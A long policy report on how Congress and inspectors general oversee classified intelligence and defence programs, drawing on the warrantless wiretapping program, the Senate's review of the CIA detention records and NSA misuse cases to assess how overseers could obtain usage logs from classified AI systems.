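The Pentagon's rules allow one staff member from each party on each defence and intelligence committee access to all the ordinary special access programs the committee oversees. For a waived program, only the chair, the senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager have access, and anyone else needs approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. Members' personal staff cannot have access to any special access program.

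These numbers may be adequate for reviewing a budget line or hearing about a planned operation, but they are far too small for reading usage logs, since a single busy office could produce thousands of sessions a week. The committee would need someone who understands how the application retrieves documents and calls tools, and probably software to search for suspicious patterns. If the model belonged to a waived program, the committee would have to ask the Pentagon to grant access to the expert it wanted to use to challenge the Pentagon's account.

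Gang of Eight briefings can be even more restrictive. Members who have attended them describe rules against taking notes, keeping copies or bringing staff. Under such rules, a member has to judge alone whether the activity described in a technical briefing is legal, and compare that briefing with the next one from memory.

The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could read a secret log aloud on the Senate floor. The Senate could still punish the senator, and agencies would probably tell the committee less afterwards. The Senate committee also has a formal procedure under which it can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The House committee used a similar rule in 2018 to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but in that case the president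 favoured the release.

### The warrantless wiretapping program

The best test of this system is a program that President George W. Bush authorised on 4 October 2001. The NSA collected international calls and emails without court orders when it suspected a link to terrorism. These included the communications of people in the United States, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act ordinarily required a court order to intercept. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom.

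On 25 October 2001 the White House briefed the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees on the program. Members of Congress and their staff received about 49 briefings between that date and January 2007, according to a joint report that five inspectors general published in July 2009. Only 17 took place before the press revealed the program in December 2005, and these were for a small group of leaders, not the full committees.

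Participants later disagreed about what they had been told. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2001, remembered a briefing about changes in technology that did not mention eavesdropping on Americans without warrants. Bush administration officials disputed this. In March 2004, when the Justice Department would not certify the eavesdropping program as lawful, the White House called in the Gang of Eight. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed that the program should continue, but several Democrats who attended denied it. The president must now keep a record of which members received a covert action finding and when, but the statute does not require a transcript of what officials told them.

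Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff or counsel, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The program continued, and Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices.

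When Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that senators have tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have demanded another meeting, written again or tried to cut the program's money in the secret part of the intelligence bill. But to win a vote on the money, he would have needed to persuade colleagues who were not allowed to know about the program.

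*The New York Times* revealed the program on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year, partly at the White House's request. The following month, the Congressional Research Service concluded in a memo that briefing only a few leaders appeared inconsistent with the law, because the program collected intelligence and was not a covert action. The administration relied on the "due regard" wording and on past practice. It briefed the full intelligence committees in May 2006, just before the Senate committee's hearing on Michael Hayden's nomination to lead the CIA. Hayden had run the NSA when the program began. In January 2007 the administration placed the surveillance under orders from the FISA court.

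The inspectors general found that the same secrecy had damaged the executive branch's own checks. The Justice Department had relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, for its first legal assessment. The department's inspector general called this "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that the lack of review had contributed to factual errors in his legal analysis. Many intelligence officials struggled to name a counterterrorism success to which the program had directly contributed, although some considered it useful. The public report has gaps because Yoo and several other central figures declined interviews.

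Nothing on the public record suggests that any of the leaders saw a list of the NSA's targets or a sample of its intercepts before the story broke. The people running the program described it to them. A briefing on a classified AI system would probably work the same way, and it could describe the system accurately without revealing that one official had used it against political opponents.

### Subpoenas, money and nominees

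When an agency refuses a request, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce records or testify. If the agency still refuses, the full chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long maintained that it will not prosecute officials who are following the president's claim of executive privilege. Congress can also arrest people on its own authority but has not done so since the 1930s.

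The House can instead ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but this is slow. Its lawsuit over a 2011 subpoena for Justice Department records on Fast and Furious, a failed gun-trafficking investigation, ended in a settlement in 2019. The statute that lets the Senate bring such suits excludes most cases against executive officials. An agency could replace its model several times before a court ruled, so a committee would have to make sure early on that nobody deleted the logs.

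A committee might subpoena the AI company, or the contractor that runs the application, for the logs. A close precedent dates from 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had requested help with warrantless national security wiretaps. The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from complying. The D.C. Circuit rejected both sides' claims to absolute authority and pushed them to negotiate over limited access to the records. A subpoena to an AI company would probably lead to a similar lawsuit. The subpoena would also yield little if the model ran on an isolated government network or under a zero data retention contract, because the company would have no log to hand over.

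Congress has more leverage through its control of funding. With narrow exceptions, agencies may spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has authorised it, and they may not spend on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. A committee could make next year's money for a classified AI system depend on access to its logs. Lawmakers are reluctant to cut off a tool that troops or analysts rely on, so they tend to restrict funding for something smaller instead.

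In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied, among other things, unedited video of its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs and the orders behind those strikes. The House Armed Services Committee tried again in the fiscal 2027 bill, which it approved on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). According to the committee Democrats' *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the bill would withhold travel money until the Secretary certified that the department was reporting execute orders, which direct forces to carry out an operation. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the Senate committee's bill also restricted officials' travel until they met set objectives.

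Congress's second attempt suggests that the first did not produce all the reporting it wanted. Losing travel money is embarrassing and inconvenient, but it doesn't stop any operation. The Secretary certifies the department's own compliance, and a committee that has never heard of an order cannot easily tell that it is missing. A similar condition for AI would work better if it required the Pentagon to deliver a sample of logs chosen by the committee, because the committee could check whether it had received them.

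The Senate can also delay or reject nominees. In late 2023 Senator Ron Wyden held up the nomination of an NSA director until the agency answered questions about buying Americans' data. In documents that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying some records of Americans' internet use without warrants, information that years of closed briefings had not made public.

That leverage has weakened. In 2025 the Senate's Republican majority changed the chamber's procedures to allow many civilian nominees below cabinet level to be confirmed in a single vote. In the Senate Intelligence Committee report, Wyden warned that the intelligence bill now before the Senate would go further by ending Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and in the Director of National Intelligence's office. These lawyers would advise on whether a secret use of AI was legal, and confirmation hearings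 are one of the few chances senators have to question them in public.

### Who controls classified information

Many of these disputes stem from the executive branch's claim that the Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive, the final say over who sees national security secrets, including in Congress. Presidents of both parties have signed oversight laws while reserving this authority.

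The claim relies heavily on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, and he appealed to a board that reviews federal dismissals. The Court ruled that the board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision on the clearance. It explained that the president's power to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

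Critics reply that *Egan* concerned an employee and a personnel board and involved no request from a congressional committee, and that the Court was interpreting a statute on dismissals. The Court also noted that courts are reluctant to interfere in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress has some power over such matters. Congress has legislated on secrets for decades, including in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the Constitution gives it power over spending and over rules for the armed forces.

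The critics have the better reading of the case, but Congress would not necessarily win every dispute. The president's claim is strongest for details of an ongoing military operation, where a leak could kill people. It is much weaker for a log of a finished session that a committee wants to read in a secure room, especially if the session concerned Americans. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a dispute quite like this, and the two sides usually negotiate instead. The executive has the stronger position because it already has the records and loses little by waiting.

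### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will chair the committees, choose the subjects of hearings and have the votes to issue subpoenas. They can also write conditions on AI spending into the first drafts of the defence and intelligence bills, and their Senate majority can refuse to confirm nominees.

A Democratic majority could have a large effect in closed committee meetings. In May 2026 Wyden filed two amendments to the secret annex of the intelligence bill. They concerned activities that he found deeply troubling. The Republican chairman ruled that Wyden had missed a deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling nine to eight, along party lines. Wyden said the majority would not let him discuss the activities. A Democratic majority could allow that debate, although the public doesn't know whether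 the activities involve AI.

The election does not give Democrats any more seats in the most restricted briefings. The Gang of Eight has four members from each party whoever wins. The chair and senior minority member of each defence committee already hear about waived programs, and some of them will swap titles.

President Trump can veto a logging law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The Justice Department will still decide whether to prosecute contempt of Congress. Agencies will still hold the logs and decide, at least at first, what is significant enough to report.

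## The Senate's review of CIA detention records

Between 2009 and 2012, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read millions of pages of CIA records on the agency's computers to establish how it had held and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their review is the best-documented case of a committee working through an agency's raw records instead of relying on briefings. Staff trying to read AI usage logs on a classified network would probably face similar conditions.

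### The destroyed videotapes

The CIA started its detention program in 2002 and for four years briefed only the committee's chair and vice chair. The other members heard about it in September 2006, a few hours before President Bush told the public. By then the agency had destroyed the best evidence, videotapes of CIA officers interrogating two early prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. It destroyed the tapes in 2005 over the objections of the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence.

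The committee learned from *The New York Times* in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed tapes of interrogations. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein's speech to the Senate, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, assured the committee that the agency had not destroyed evidence, because officers had also described the interrogations in written cables to headquarters. He called the cables "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes. The committee could no longer compare the two, but Hayden offered to let it read the cables.

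Two committee staff members spent many months of nights and weekends at the CIA reading thousands of them. In early 2009 they reported that the interrogations and the conditions in the prisons had been far harsher than the CIA had told the committee. The committee could investigate further because the CIA had destroyed only one of its two records of these events. On 5 March 2009 the committee, which Feinstein now chaired, voted 14 to 1 to review the whole program.

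### A reading room on the CIA's network

The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations, and had threatened a subpoena. The CIA preferred a deal to a long court fight, so Leon Panetta, its new director, offered to make the documents available in a building that the agency leased in northern Virginia. Under the compromise, the committee let the CIA keep the documents in exchange for letting the staff read them unredacted, including the real names of officers and the locations of secret prisons.

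The CIA built a network for the review called RDINet, after "rendition, detention and interrogation". On 2 June 2009 the committee's leaders asked for a "stand-alone computer system" with a drive reserved for the committee. CIA technicians would be able to maintain it but not pass on what they saw. Panetta replied that other CIA staff would also need access, to load documents and to black out material leaving the building.

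According to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), the two sides never signed a final agreement, and the CIA never built the separate system they had discussed. Instead, it put the documents in a shared database and used access permissions to control which ones the committee's staff could open. The CIA owned all the equipment. Its technicians could see the entire network, and its security monitors recorded nearly all activity on it, including on the Senate side. Each time the staff logged in, they clicked past a warning that the agency might monitor them.

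The CIA had outside contractors read each document several times before releasing it, to find irrelevant material and anything the president might withhold under executive privilege. Feinstein complained that the contractors would not otherwise have had access to such secrets, while the Senate staff waiting for the documents already had full clearance. By March 2014 the CIA had delivered 6.2 million pages, without an index. The staff asked for a search tool and printed or saved copies of the most important documents.

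According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the White House withheld about 9,400 additional documents from the committee while considering whether to claim privilege.

### The documents that disappeared

In May 2010 the staff noticed they could no longer open some documents they had already received. CIA personnel at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed the contractors who ran the computers, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. Feinstein eventually learned that the CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents, or pages of documents, in February and about 50 more in May.

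The CIA board said that 926 documents were removed, all in May. It said someone had mixed them in with the others by mistake, before the CIA had screened them for privilege. White House lawyers then reviewed them, and the agency returned most and kept the rest. The CIA apologised on 17 May, and both it and the White House counsel promised that it would not happen again.

The CIA's explanation may well be true, but the episode showed that the agency could take records back from its overseers without telling them. The staff found out because they looked for documents they had seen before. With millions of pages and no index, they would probably never have noticed the loss of a document that none of them had opened.

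### The Panetta Review

While the Senate staff worked, CIA officers were summarising the same records for Panetta. The agency halted the summaries in early 2010 because of a Justice Department inquiry into the interrogations. Later that year the Senate staff found drafts of the summaries on RDINet. According to Feinstein, these drafts, now known as the Panetta Review, acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the CIA. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the staff's side of the network too, but the staff had already made copies.

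The drafts became more important in June 2013, when the CIA sent its official response to the committee's study. In Feinstein's account, the response disputed points that the agency's own reviewers had accepted. Committee staff then took a printed portion of the drafts to a safe in their Capitol Hill offices, where the CIA could not delete it. Feinstein justified this by pointing to the destroyed tapes and the vanished documents. The 2009 letters had called for CIA reviewers to check documents before they left the building, but the staff skipped that step and blacked out the sensitive names and places themselves.

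The CIA considered the drafts privileged and outside the scope of the study, which it believed ended on 22 January 2009. In a letter the CIA later released, John Brennan, by then its director, told Feinstein that her staff might have "improperly obtained and/or retained" them. Feinstein replied in the March speech that the committee's requests had no end date, that Congress does not recognise such claims of privilege over documents it has been given, and that the staff had found the drafts with the CIA's own search tool.

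That tool had a fault that sometimes gave the staff access to documents the CIA had meant to keep on its own side, and the agency did not fix it until April 2013. The staff could therefore have found the drafts in an ordinary search. A CIA security team concluded that someone had gone straight to the folder and copied the files, but one of its members could not explain how that person knew where to look. The public record does not establish how the staff found the drafts.

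### The search of the committee's files

In November 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete Panetta Review, and the agency refused on 8 January 2014. By then a CIA lawyer suspected that the staff already had part of it, because of the request itself, familiar wording in a draft of the study, and a staff member's remark about having seen "the real response".

On about 9 January, CIA technicians searched the whole network for the files' names and found the files on the drive used by the committee's Democratic staff. The lawyer then asked the agency's monitors to find out who had opened or printed them, but warned that this was not to become "a fishing expedition". On 14 January Brennan ordered the work to stop. The next day he told Feinstein and the vice chair, Saxby Chambliss, about the search and proposed a joint investigation, which the committee declined. The CIA's Office of Security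 carried on anyway. It ran a keyword search of the Democratic staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The board later counted five and considered none of them important.

The security team also found from the monitoring data that one staff member had opened at least 166 of the restricted files, and that four others had received copies from 9 November 2010 onwards. The CIA could therefore reconstruct what its overseers had been reading more than three years earlier. It could have used this ability to anticipate the committee's questions, though there is no public evidence that it did. A reviewer's searches reveal what the reviewer suspects, and anyone examining usage logs on an agency's system would leave the same kind of record.

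On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. This official had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the detention program, and the study named the official more than 1,600 times. Feinstein made the dispute public in the Senate on 11 March, saying that the CIA's search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers and calling the crimes report "a potential effort to intimidate this staff".

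### Two inquiries, opposite conclusions

The CIA's inspector general investigated the search. The resulting report, *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), completed on 18 July, found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the committee's drive. The inspector general read the 2009 letters as creating a common understanding that only technicians could enter the committee's area, and only to keep the system running. The inspector general also found that the three technicians had not been candid in their first interviews and that the crimes report against the Senate staff had no factual basis. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the CIA employees. Brennan, who had defended the agency for months, apologised to Feinstein and Chambliss.

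Brennan also appointed an accountability board to decide whether the five should face discipline. Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator, led it, and three of its five members were CIA officers. The board recommended no punishment, noting that nobody had signed an agreement or written down what to do about a suspected security breach. Senate staff had sometimes asked the CIA to search their side of the network for missing documents. The monitors had caught earlier misconduct by staff members, one of whom had tried to get around a block on printing a sensitive document. The board accepted that reading the emails was wrong, but blamed poor communication. It rejected the finding about candour, partly because the inspector general had kept no full record of the interviews.

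The inspector general had the stronger case, although the board was right that the rules were incomplete. Finding a document for a staff member who asks for help is very different from secretly investigating that person. Even the unsigned draft agreement allowed only technicians in without the committee's permission. Wyden (2014), in *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee*, added that the CIA had itself told a court that the staff's work on those computers was "the property of the Committee". But the board's view decided what happened to the five employees.

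### What the records established

The committee adopted the study in December 2012 by nine votes to six and published a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December 2014. The full study, more than 6,700 pages long, remains classified. In a press release found among emails from the Justice Department (2014), the committee's main conclusions were that the harsh interrogation methods had not been effective and that the CIA had badly mismanaged the program and misled policymakers and the public about its results and brutality.

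Much of the evidence consisted of CIA records that contradicted what the CIA had told others. The agency told the Justice Department that no senator had objected to the techniques, although several had, some in writing. The staff also found a photograph of a well-worn waterboard, surrounded by buckets of water, at a site where the CIA claimed never to have used one. When the staff asked about the photograph in 2013, the agency could not explain it.

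Six Republicans rejected the study's main conclusions in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). They argued that the program had saved lives and that the committee had made serious errors because it interviewed no witnesses. The CIA had refused to make its employees testify while they were at risk of prosecution, and the Republican staff had withdrawn in 2009 partly for that reason. But the Justice Department closed its inquiry in August 2012, more than three months before the committee voted, and the committee still did not call the witnesses. It used interviews that the CIA's inspector general and historians had already conducted, which were a partial substitute because the staff could not question the people involved themselves.

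The CIA also objected, accepting some of the criticism but disputing much of the rest, and Brennan maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence. In one case, the CIA had credited the interrogation of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, with helping lead to the arrest of an al-Qaeda agent named Saleh al-Marri. The records showed that al-Marri was already in custody in December 2001, more than a year before the CIA captured Mohammed. The agency conceded the error but replied that Mohammed's information had helped to prosecute al-Marri. The dates disproved the original claim, but they could not establish whether the interrogations were worthwhile, let alone whether gentler questioning would have produced the same information.

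The study succeeded despite the CIA's control of the network largely because officers had written so much at the time, for their own purposes. In May 2009 Panetta also ordered the agency to preserve everything related to the program. President Obama had already ended it, so the CIA's new leaders had less reason to protect it. The staff also had years to compare documents. They could do much less where officers had written little. The CIA kept few formal records of the detainees at one prison, and the committee concluded that a full account of how the agency had treated particular prisoners might never be possible.

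The committee sent the full study to several agencies so that officials could learn from it. In January 2015 its new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked Obama to return the copies. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for the study's release, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2017, as the ACLU's *Senate Torture Report* recounts. Yahoo News reported in 2016 that the CIA inspector general's office had destroyed its copy by mistake, though other copies existed. The committee never obtained its own full set of the millions of CIA pages on which it based the study.

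## Inspectors general: access from inside the agency

In May 2003, staff from the CIA inspector general's office watched the agency's interrogation videotapes at the overseas post that held them. Senate staff never saw the tapes, which the CIA destroyed more than two years later. The inspector general's staff compared the tapes with written logs and cables and found that the tapes were missing 21 hours, including two waterboarding sessions. They also concluded that interrogators had used the waterboard differently from how the CIA had described it to the Justice Department. The inspector general put these findings in a 2004 review, which the government released in redacted form in 2009.

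The staff could do this because they worked for the CIA, held its clearances and did not have to negotiate for a reading room. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General* (2016) counted permanent inspector general offices in more than 70 federal agencies. The CIA was the last major agency without a statutory one. Congress created the office in late 1989, but *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (Kaiser, 1989) found that it had less autonomy than its counterparts.

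### What an inspector general may see

The intelligence community's inspector general works in the office of the Director of National Intelligence and can examine matters across all 18 intelligence agencies and offices. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this official "direct access to all records" that relate to the programs the Director is responsible for. These records include usage logs from frontier models. An agency may not withhold a record solely because of its classification or compartment. The inspector general is also entitled to interview contractors' employees, which would include an AI company's cleared engineers if the company worked for an intelligence agency.

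The inspector general does not need a complaint or a request from Congress to start a review, and could audit a random month of AI sessions without suspecting anyone. This is an advantage over an intelligence committee, which usually learns about a program from the agency running it.

The CIA's inspector general has nearly the same right, but the U.S. Code provision for that office lacks the sentence about classification and compartments. The inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department operate under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which covers most of the government and also entitles them to all their agencies' records.

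None of these officials can seize a log from an agency that refuses to hand it over. The inspectors general of the intelligence community and the CIA may subpoena private companies, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena, so either could compel an AI company to hand over any logs it had kept. To get records from government agencies, they must use other means. If an agency employee refuses to cooperate, the inspector general must rely on the agency's leadership to discipline or dismiss that person. This works much better against a server administrator than against the director's own staff.

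In the invented case of the forty political opponents, an inspector general who obtained the log would still have to establish who was at the keyboard. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) describes a senior executive who gave an assistant the passwords to the executive's account on a classified system. The assistant apparently used the account only for office work, but the system would have recorded the assistant's actions under the executive's name. An official accused of profiling opponents could claim that someone else had used the account, and investigators would need door records, machine locations or witnesses to test the claim.

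Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, normally through the agency head, who has 30 days to add comments and pass the report on. If they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" abuse, they must tell the agency head immediately, and the head must inform the intelligence committees within seven days. The intelligence community's inspector general must report directly to the committees when an investigation focuses on an official appointed by the president or the Director of National Intelligence, or on the head of an agency. The CIA's inspector general has a similar duty for a list of top posts. If the official in the invented case ranked below those levels, the inspector general would report through the agency head.

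An inspector general can recommend action but not order it, as the accountability board's leniency after the search of the Senate staff's files showed. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) records that 18 employees faced discipline over the office's findings in the six months to March 2025, and that five of them resigned or retired first. The agency accepted all the office's recommendations in that period, but 228 recommendations were still open, some of them dating from 2011.

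### Inquiries that an agency head can stop

Congress gave the heads of these agencies the power to forbid an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, a restriction most inspectors general do not face.

| Inspector general | Who can stop an inquiry, and why | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community | The Director of National Intelligence, to protect "vital national security interests" | The Director's reasons, within seven days |
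| CIA | The CIA director, on the same ground; the director can also block a subpoena | The director's reasons, within seven days |
| NSA | The Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence, on the same ground | The Secretary's reasons, within seven days |
| Defense Department | The Secretary of Defense, if the inquiry needs information on operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 |

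The Pentagon's version is the broadest. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* places the Defense Department's inspector general under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for any audit or investigation that requires access to such information. Nearly every review of a frontier model on a classified military network would require such access. The U.S. Code gives the Attorney General similar authority over the Justice Department's inspector general, who oversees the FBI.

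An agency head who wanted to hide the forty profiles would have a strong reason not to use this power, because senators who had never heard of the profiles would then know what to ask about. Within a week, both intelligence committees would receive a written statement that the head had stopped an inquiry, and the CIA and intelligence community inspectors general may send the committees their own comments on that statement.

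An agency head who wants to withhold a log is safer delaying than formally prohibiting access. If the head keeps promising the log for next month, nothing has been formally prohibited, so the seven-day period never starts. An inspector general who cannot get important documents "after exhausting all possible alternatives" must report this to the committees, but deciding when the alternatives are exhausted could easily take months.

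### The FBI's argument over "all records"

The longest public dispute over access concerned the FBI. In 2010, the bureau's lawyers began arguing that laws protecting grand jury evidence, wiretap recordings and consumer credit files overrode the inspector general's right to see all records. FBI staff began checking files for such material before handing them over, and the Justice Department's leaders had to approve some releases. Michael Horowitz, who became the department's inspector general in 2012, complained to Congress repeatedly that this slowed his reviews and let the people under review decide what he saw.

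In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions bind the executive branch, largely sided with the FBI. It reasoned that the words "all records" in the 1978 act were too general to override specific secrecy laws. Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law in December 2016. The act gives inspectors general access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a provision passed by Congress expressly mentions the inspector general and limits access. The Justice Department's inspector general has since examined the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and more recently its searches of Section 702 data.

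The 2016 law left in place the powers to stop an inquiry, because they expressly mention the inspector general. It also amended only the 1978 act, so it does not cover the CIA's or the intelligence community's inspector general. An agency lawyer could tell either of them, much as the FBI's lawyers did, that a usage log contains wiretap material protected by a specific secrecy law. That argument would be weak against a right to "all records", but it was arguably weak in 2010 too, and the dispute took six years to resolve.

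### Fox's complaint about access

Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's current inspector general, says the right to direct access means little in practice. Fox's *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for a closed House Intelligence Committee hearing on 24 June, says the office "is not able to look directly under the hood" because the agencies control access to their own systems, people and records. It describes a pattern of "delay, deter, deny" and calls the law "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

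The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community has no technical means of its own to reach most records outside the Director's office, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). It must often rely on parts of an agency that may be close to the people under investigation, or led by them, which creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". For AI logs, the inspector general would have to ask the agency to run the search and then trust the result.

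Three of Fox's cases involved long delays. In June 2021 a contractor searched 159 people's security profiles without authorisation. The profiles contained personal histories and foreign contacts, which a foreign intelligence service could use to pick out recruits. The office coordinated with the FBI for 16 months before it could first interview the contractor, and removing the contractor took another 15 months. In a second case, an employee who had bought illegal gun parts from a Chinese company kept their job and clearance during the 19 months the Justice Department took to decide not to prosecute. In a third, a former senior official was first interviewed more than three years after an inquiry began into the official's lobbying for contracts.

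The contractor's case is the closest to misuse of an AI system because one insider looked up many people. But the office knew how many profiles the contractor had searched, and Fox did not blame missing records for the delay. The delay came from coordination with the FBI and then from removal.

A fourth case does concern records. In January 2026 Fox received a complaint that another agency's security office had investigated employees of the Director of National Intelligence without authority. Fox asked for all the agency's records on the matter, including those of its inspector general. Days later, that inspector general's office replied that it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier. Fox had to rule on the complaint after 14 days, unsure of having the necessary evidence.

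Fox was asking for more power and chose the cases accordingly. The statement does not name the other agency or include its side. By contrast, the NSA's inspector general, who works inside the agency, reported in both 2023 and 2025 that the NSA had not refused, delayed or restricted access to any records. This is also an office's account of its own access, but the two accounts are compatible. An inspector general probably gets records more easily from its own agency than from seventeen other organisations. This would favour relying on the NSA's own inspector general for the NSA's AI logs, and on Fox's office when a case crosses agencies or when an agency's inspector general is too close to its leaders.

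### The Parity Act

Fox's main request is the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act, which would let the office employ criminal investigators who can execute warrants, make arrests and carry firearms. Fox noted that 25 other inspectors general already have this authority. The House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a version of the proposal. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* names Rick Crawford, the House Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman, and Senator Chuck Grassley as its backers in Congress.

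Organised opposition is hard to find, but there is a reasonable case against the bill. Prosecutors and the FBI caused much of the delay in Fox's examples, and an inspector general's armed investigators would still need a prosecutor to bring charges. Fox wrote that these investigators could "compel testimony", but the powers the office listed in its report to Congress do not include this. Arrest powers also would not have produced the missing documents in January 2026, because the obstacle was another federal office that did not disclose its own review.

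Whistleblowers may also have reason to worry. The office that takes their confidential complaints coordinates leak cases across the intelligence agencies, and it reports to a Director who can halt its investigations. An analyst unsure whether a complaint breaks secrecy rules might hesitate to take it to an office that could arrest people for leaking. Supporters can fairly answer that the inspectors general at the Justice and Defense departments already combine these roles. The bill would probably speed up some criminal cases, including the gun parts case. But the office's less prominent request for secure technical connections to the agencies' systems matters more for reading AI logs.

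### How deliberate misuse came to light at the NSA

The best public evidence on whether logs expose abusers is a September 2013 letter to Senator Grassley from George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general. Ellard wrote that the agency had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of its surveillance tools since 2003. Most involved employees spying on partners, former partners or spouses.

Log audits caught some of them quickly. On his first day with access to the system, one member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, an American. An audit at his site found the searches four days later. He said he had wanted to practise using the system.

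At least three others reported themselves, two of them in connection with polygraph tests. One had monitored a foreign girlfriend's telephone for about a month in 2003 and admitted it in 2005. Another had looked up a girlfriend's number in 2004 and reported it only in 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph. The most serious offender listened to foreign women's calls on nine telephone numbers between 1998 and 2003. Investigators found out because one of the women, who worked for the US government, suspected him and told a colleague.

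The NSA had systems that recorded searches and staff who audited them, yet people misused the tools for months or years without anyone noticing. The list contains only confirmed cases, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of all misuse the audits caught. It is also old, and the NSA's auditing has probably improved since.

A log from a frontier model might make some of this easier. A search for a telephone number looks the same whether the number belongs to a terrorist or a girlfriend, but someone who asks a model why a partner has been distant has written down the motive. But an official who knows that the request must look like counterintelligence will word it that way. The people on Ellard's list were also fairly junior and had to take polygraphs. Senior political appointees often don't have to, and their subordinates are less likely to question what they search for.

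At the time of the letter, the NSA's director could appoint and remove the agency's inspector general. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, Congress changed this in 2014 to make the inspector general independent of the director, particularly on privacy. Robert Storch, the first NSA inspector general nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, took office in January 2018.

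### Urgent-concern complaints

Someone who notices a colleague misusing a model can report it to an inspector general as an "urgent concern", a legal route for getting classified complaints to Congress. The route covers serious abuses and violations of law in intelligence activities, false statements to Congress, and retaliation against people who report them. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency head must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days.

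In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The officer also alleged that White House staff had moved the record of Trump's call with Ukraine's president to a computer system meant for especially sensitive information. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, did not forward it within seven days. The Office of Legal Counsel advised Maguire that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

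Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee in September that a complaint existed, without describing its contents. The committee subpoenaed it and received it on 25 September, about three weeks late. The House impeached Trump that December, and he dismissed Atkinson the following April.

Congress closed the gap in 2022 by giving the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The definition covers any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security. A complaint about the forty profiles would very likely meet that definition.

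The law leaves a different gap when the inspector general finds a complaint not credible. The employee may still go to the committees, but must first get instructions from the Director of National Intelligence on how to do so securely, and the law sets no deadline for giving them. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a 2025 complaint about the Director herself, Tulsi Gabbard, still had not reached Congress about eight months after an intelligence employee filed it. The inspector general's office had found the allegation against her not credible. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and denied obstructing it, and congressional leaders saw a version that month.

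According to Fox, the office received 52 urgent-concern complaints over five fiscal years, and its handling of them suffered from "systemic delays and coordination problems". It received seven in the six months to March 2026 and sent none to Congress. Of those seven, the office judged three neither urgent nor credible, two came from people not entitled to use the procedure, one person withdrew their complaint, and one case remained open.

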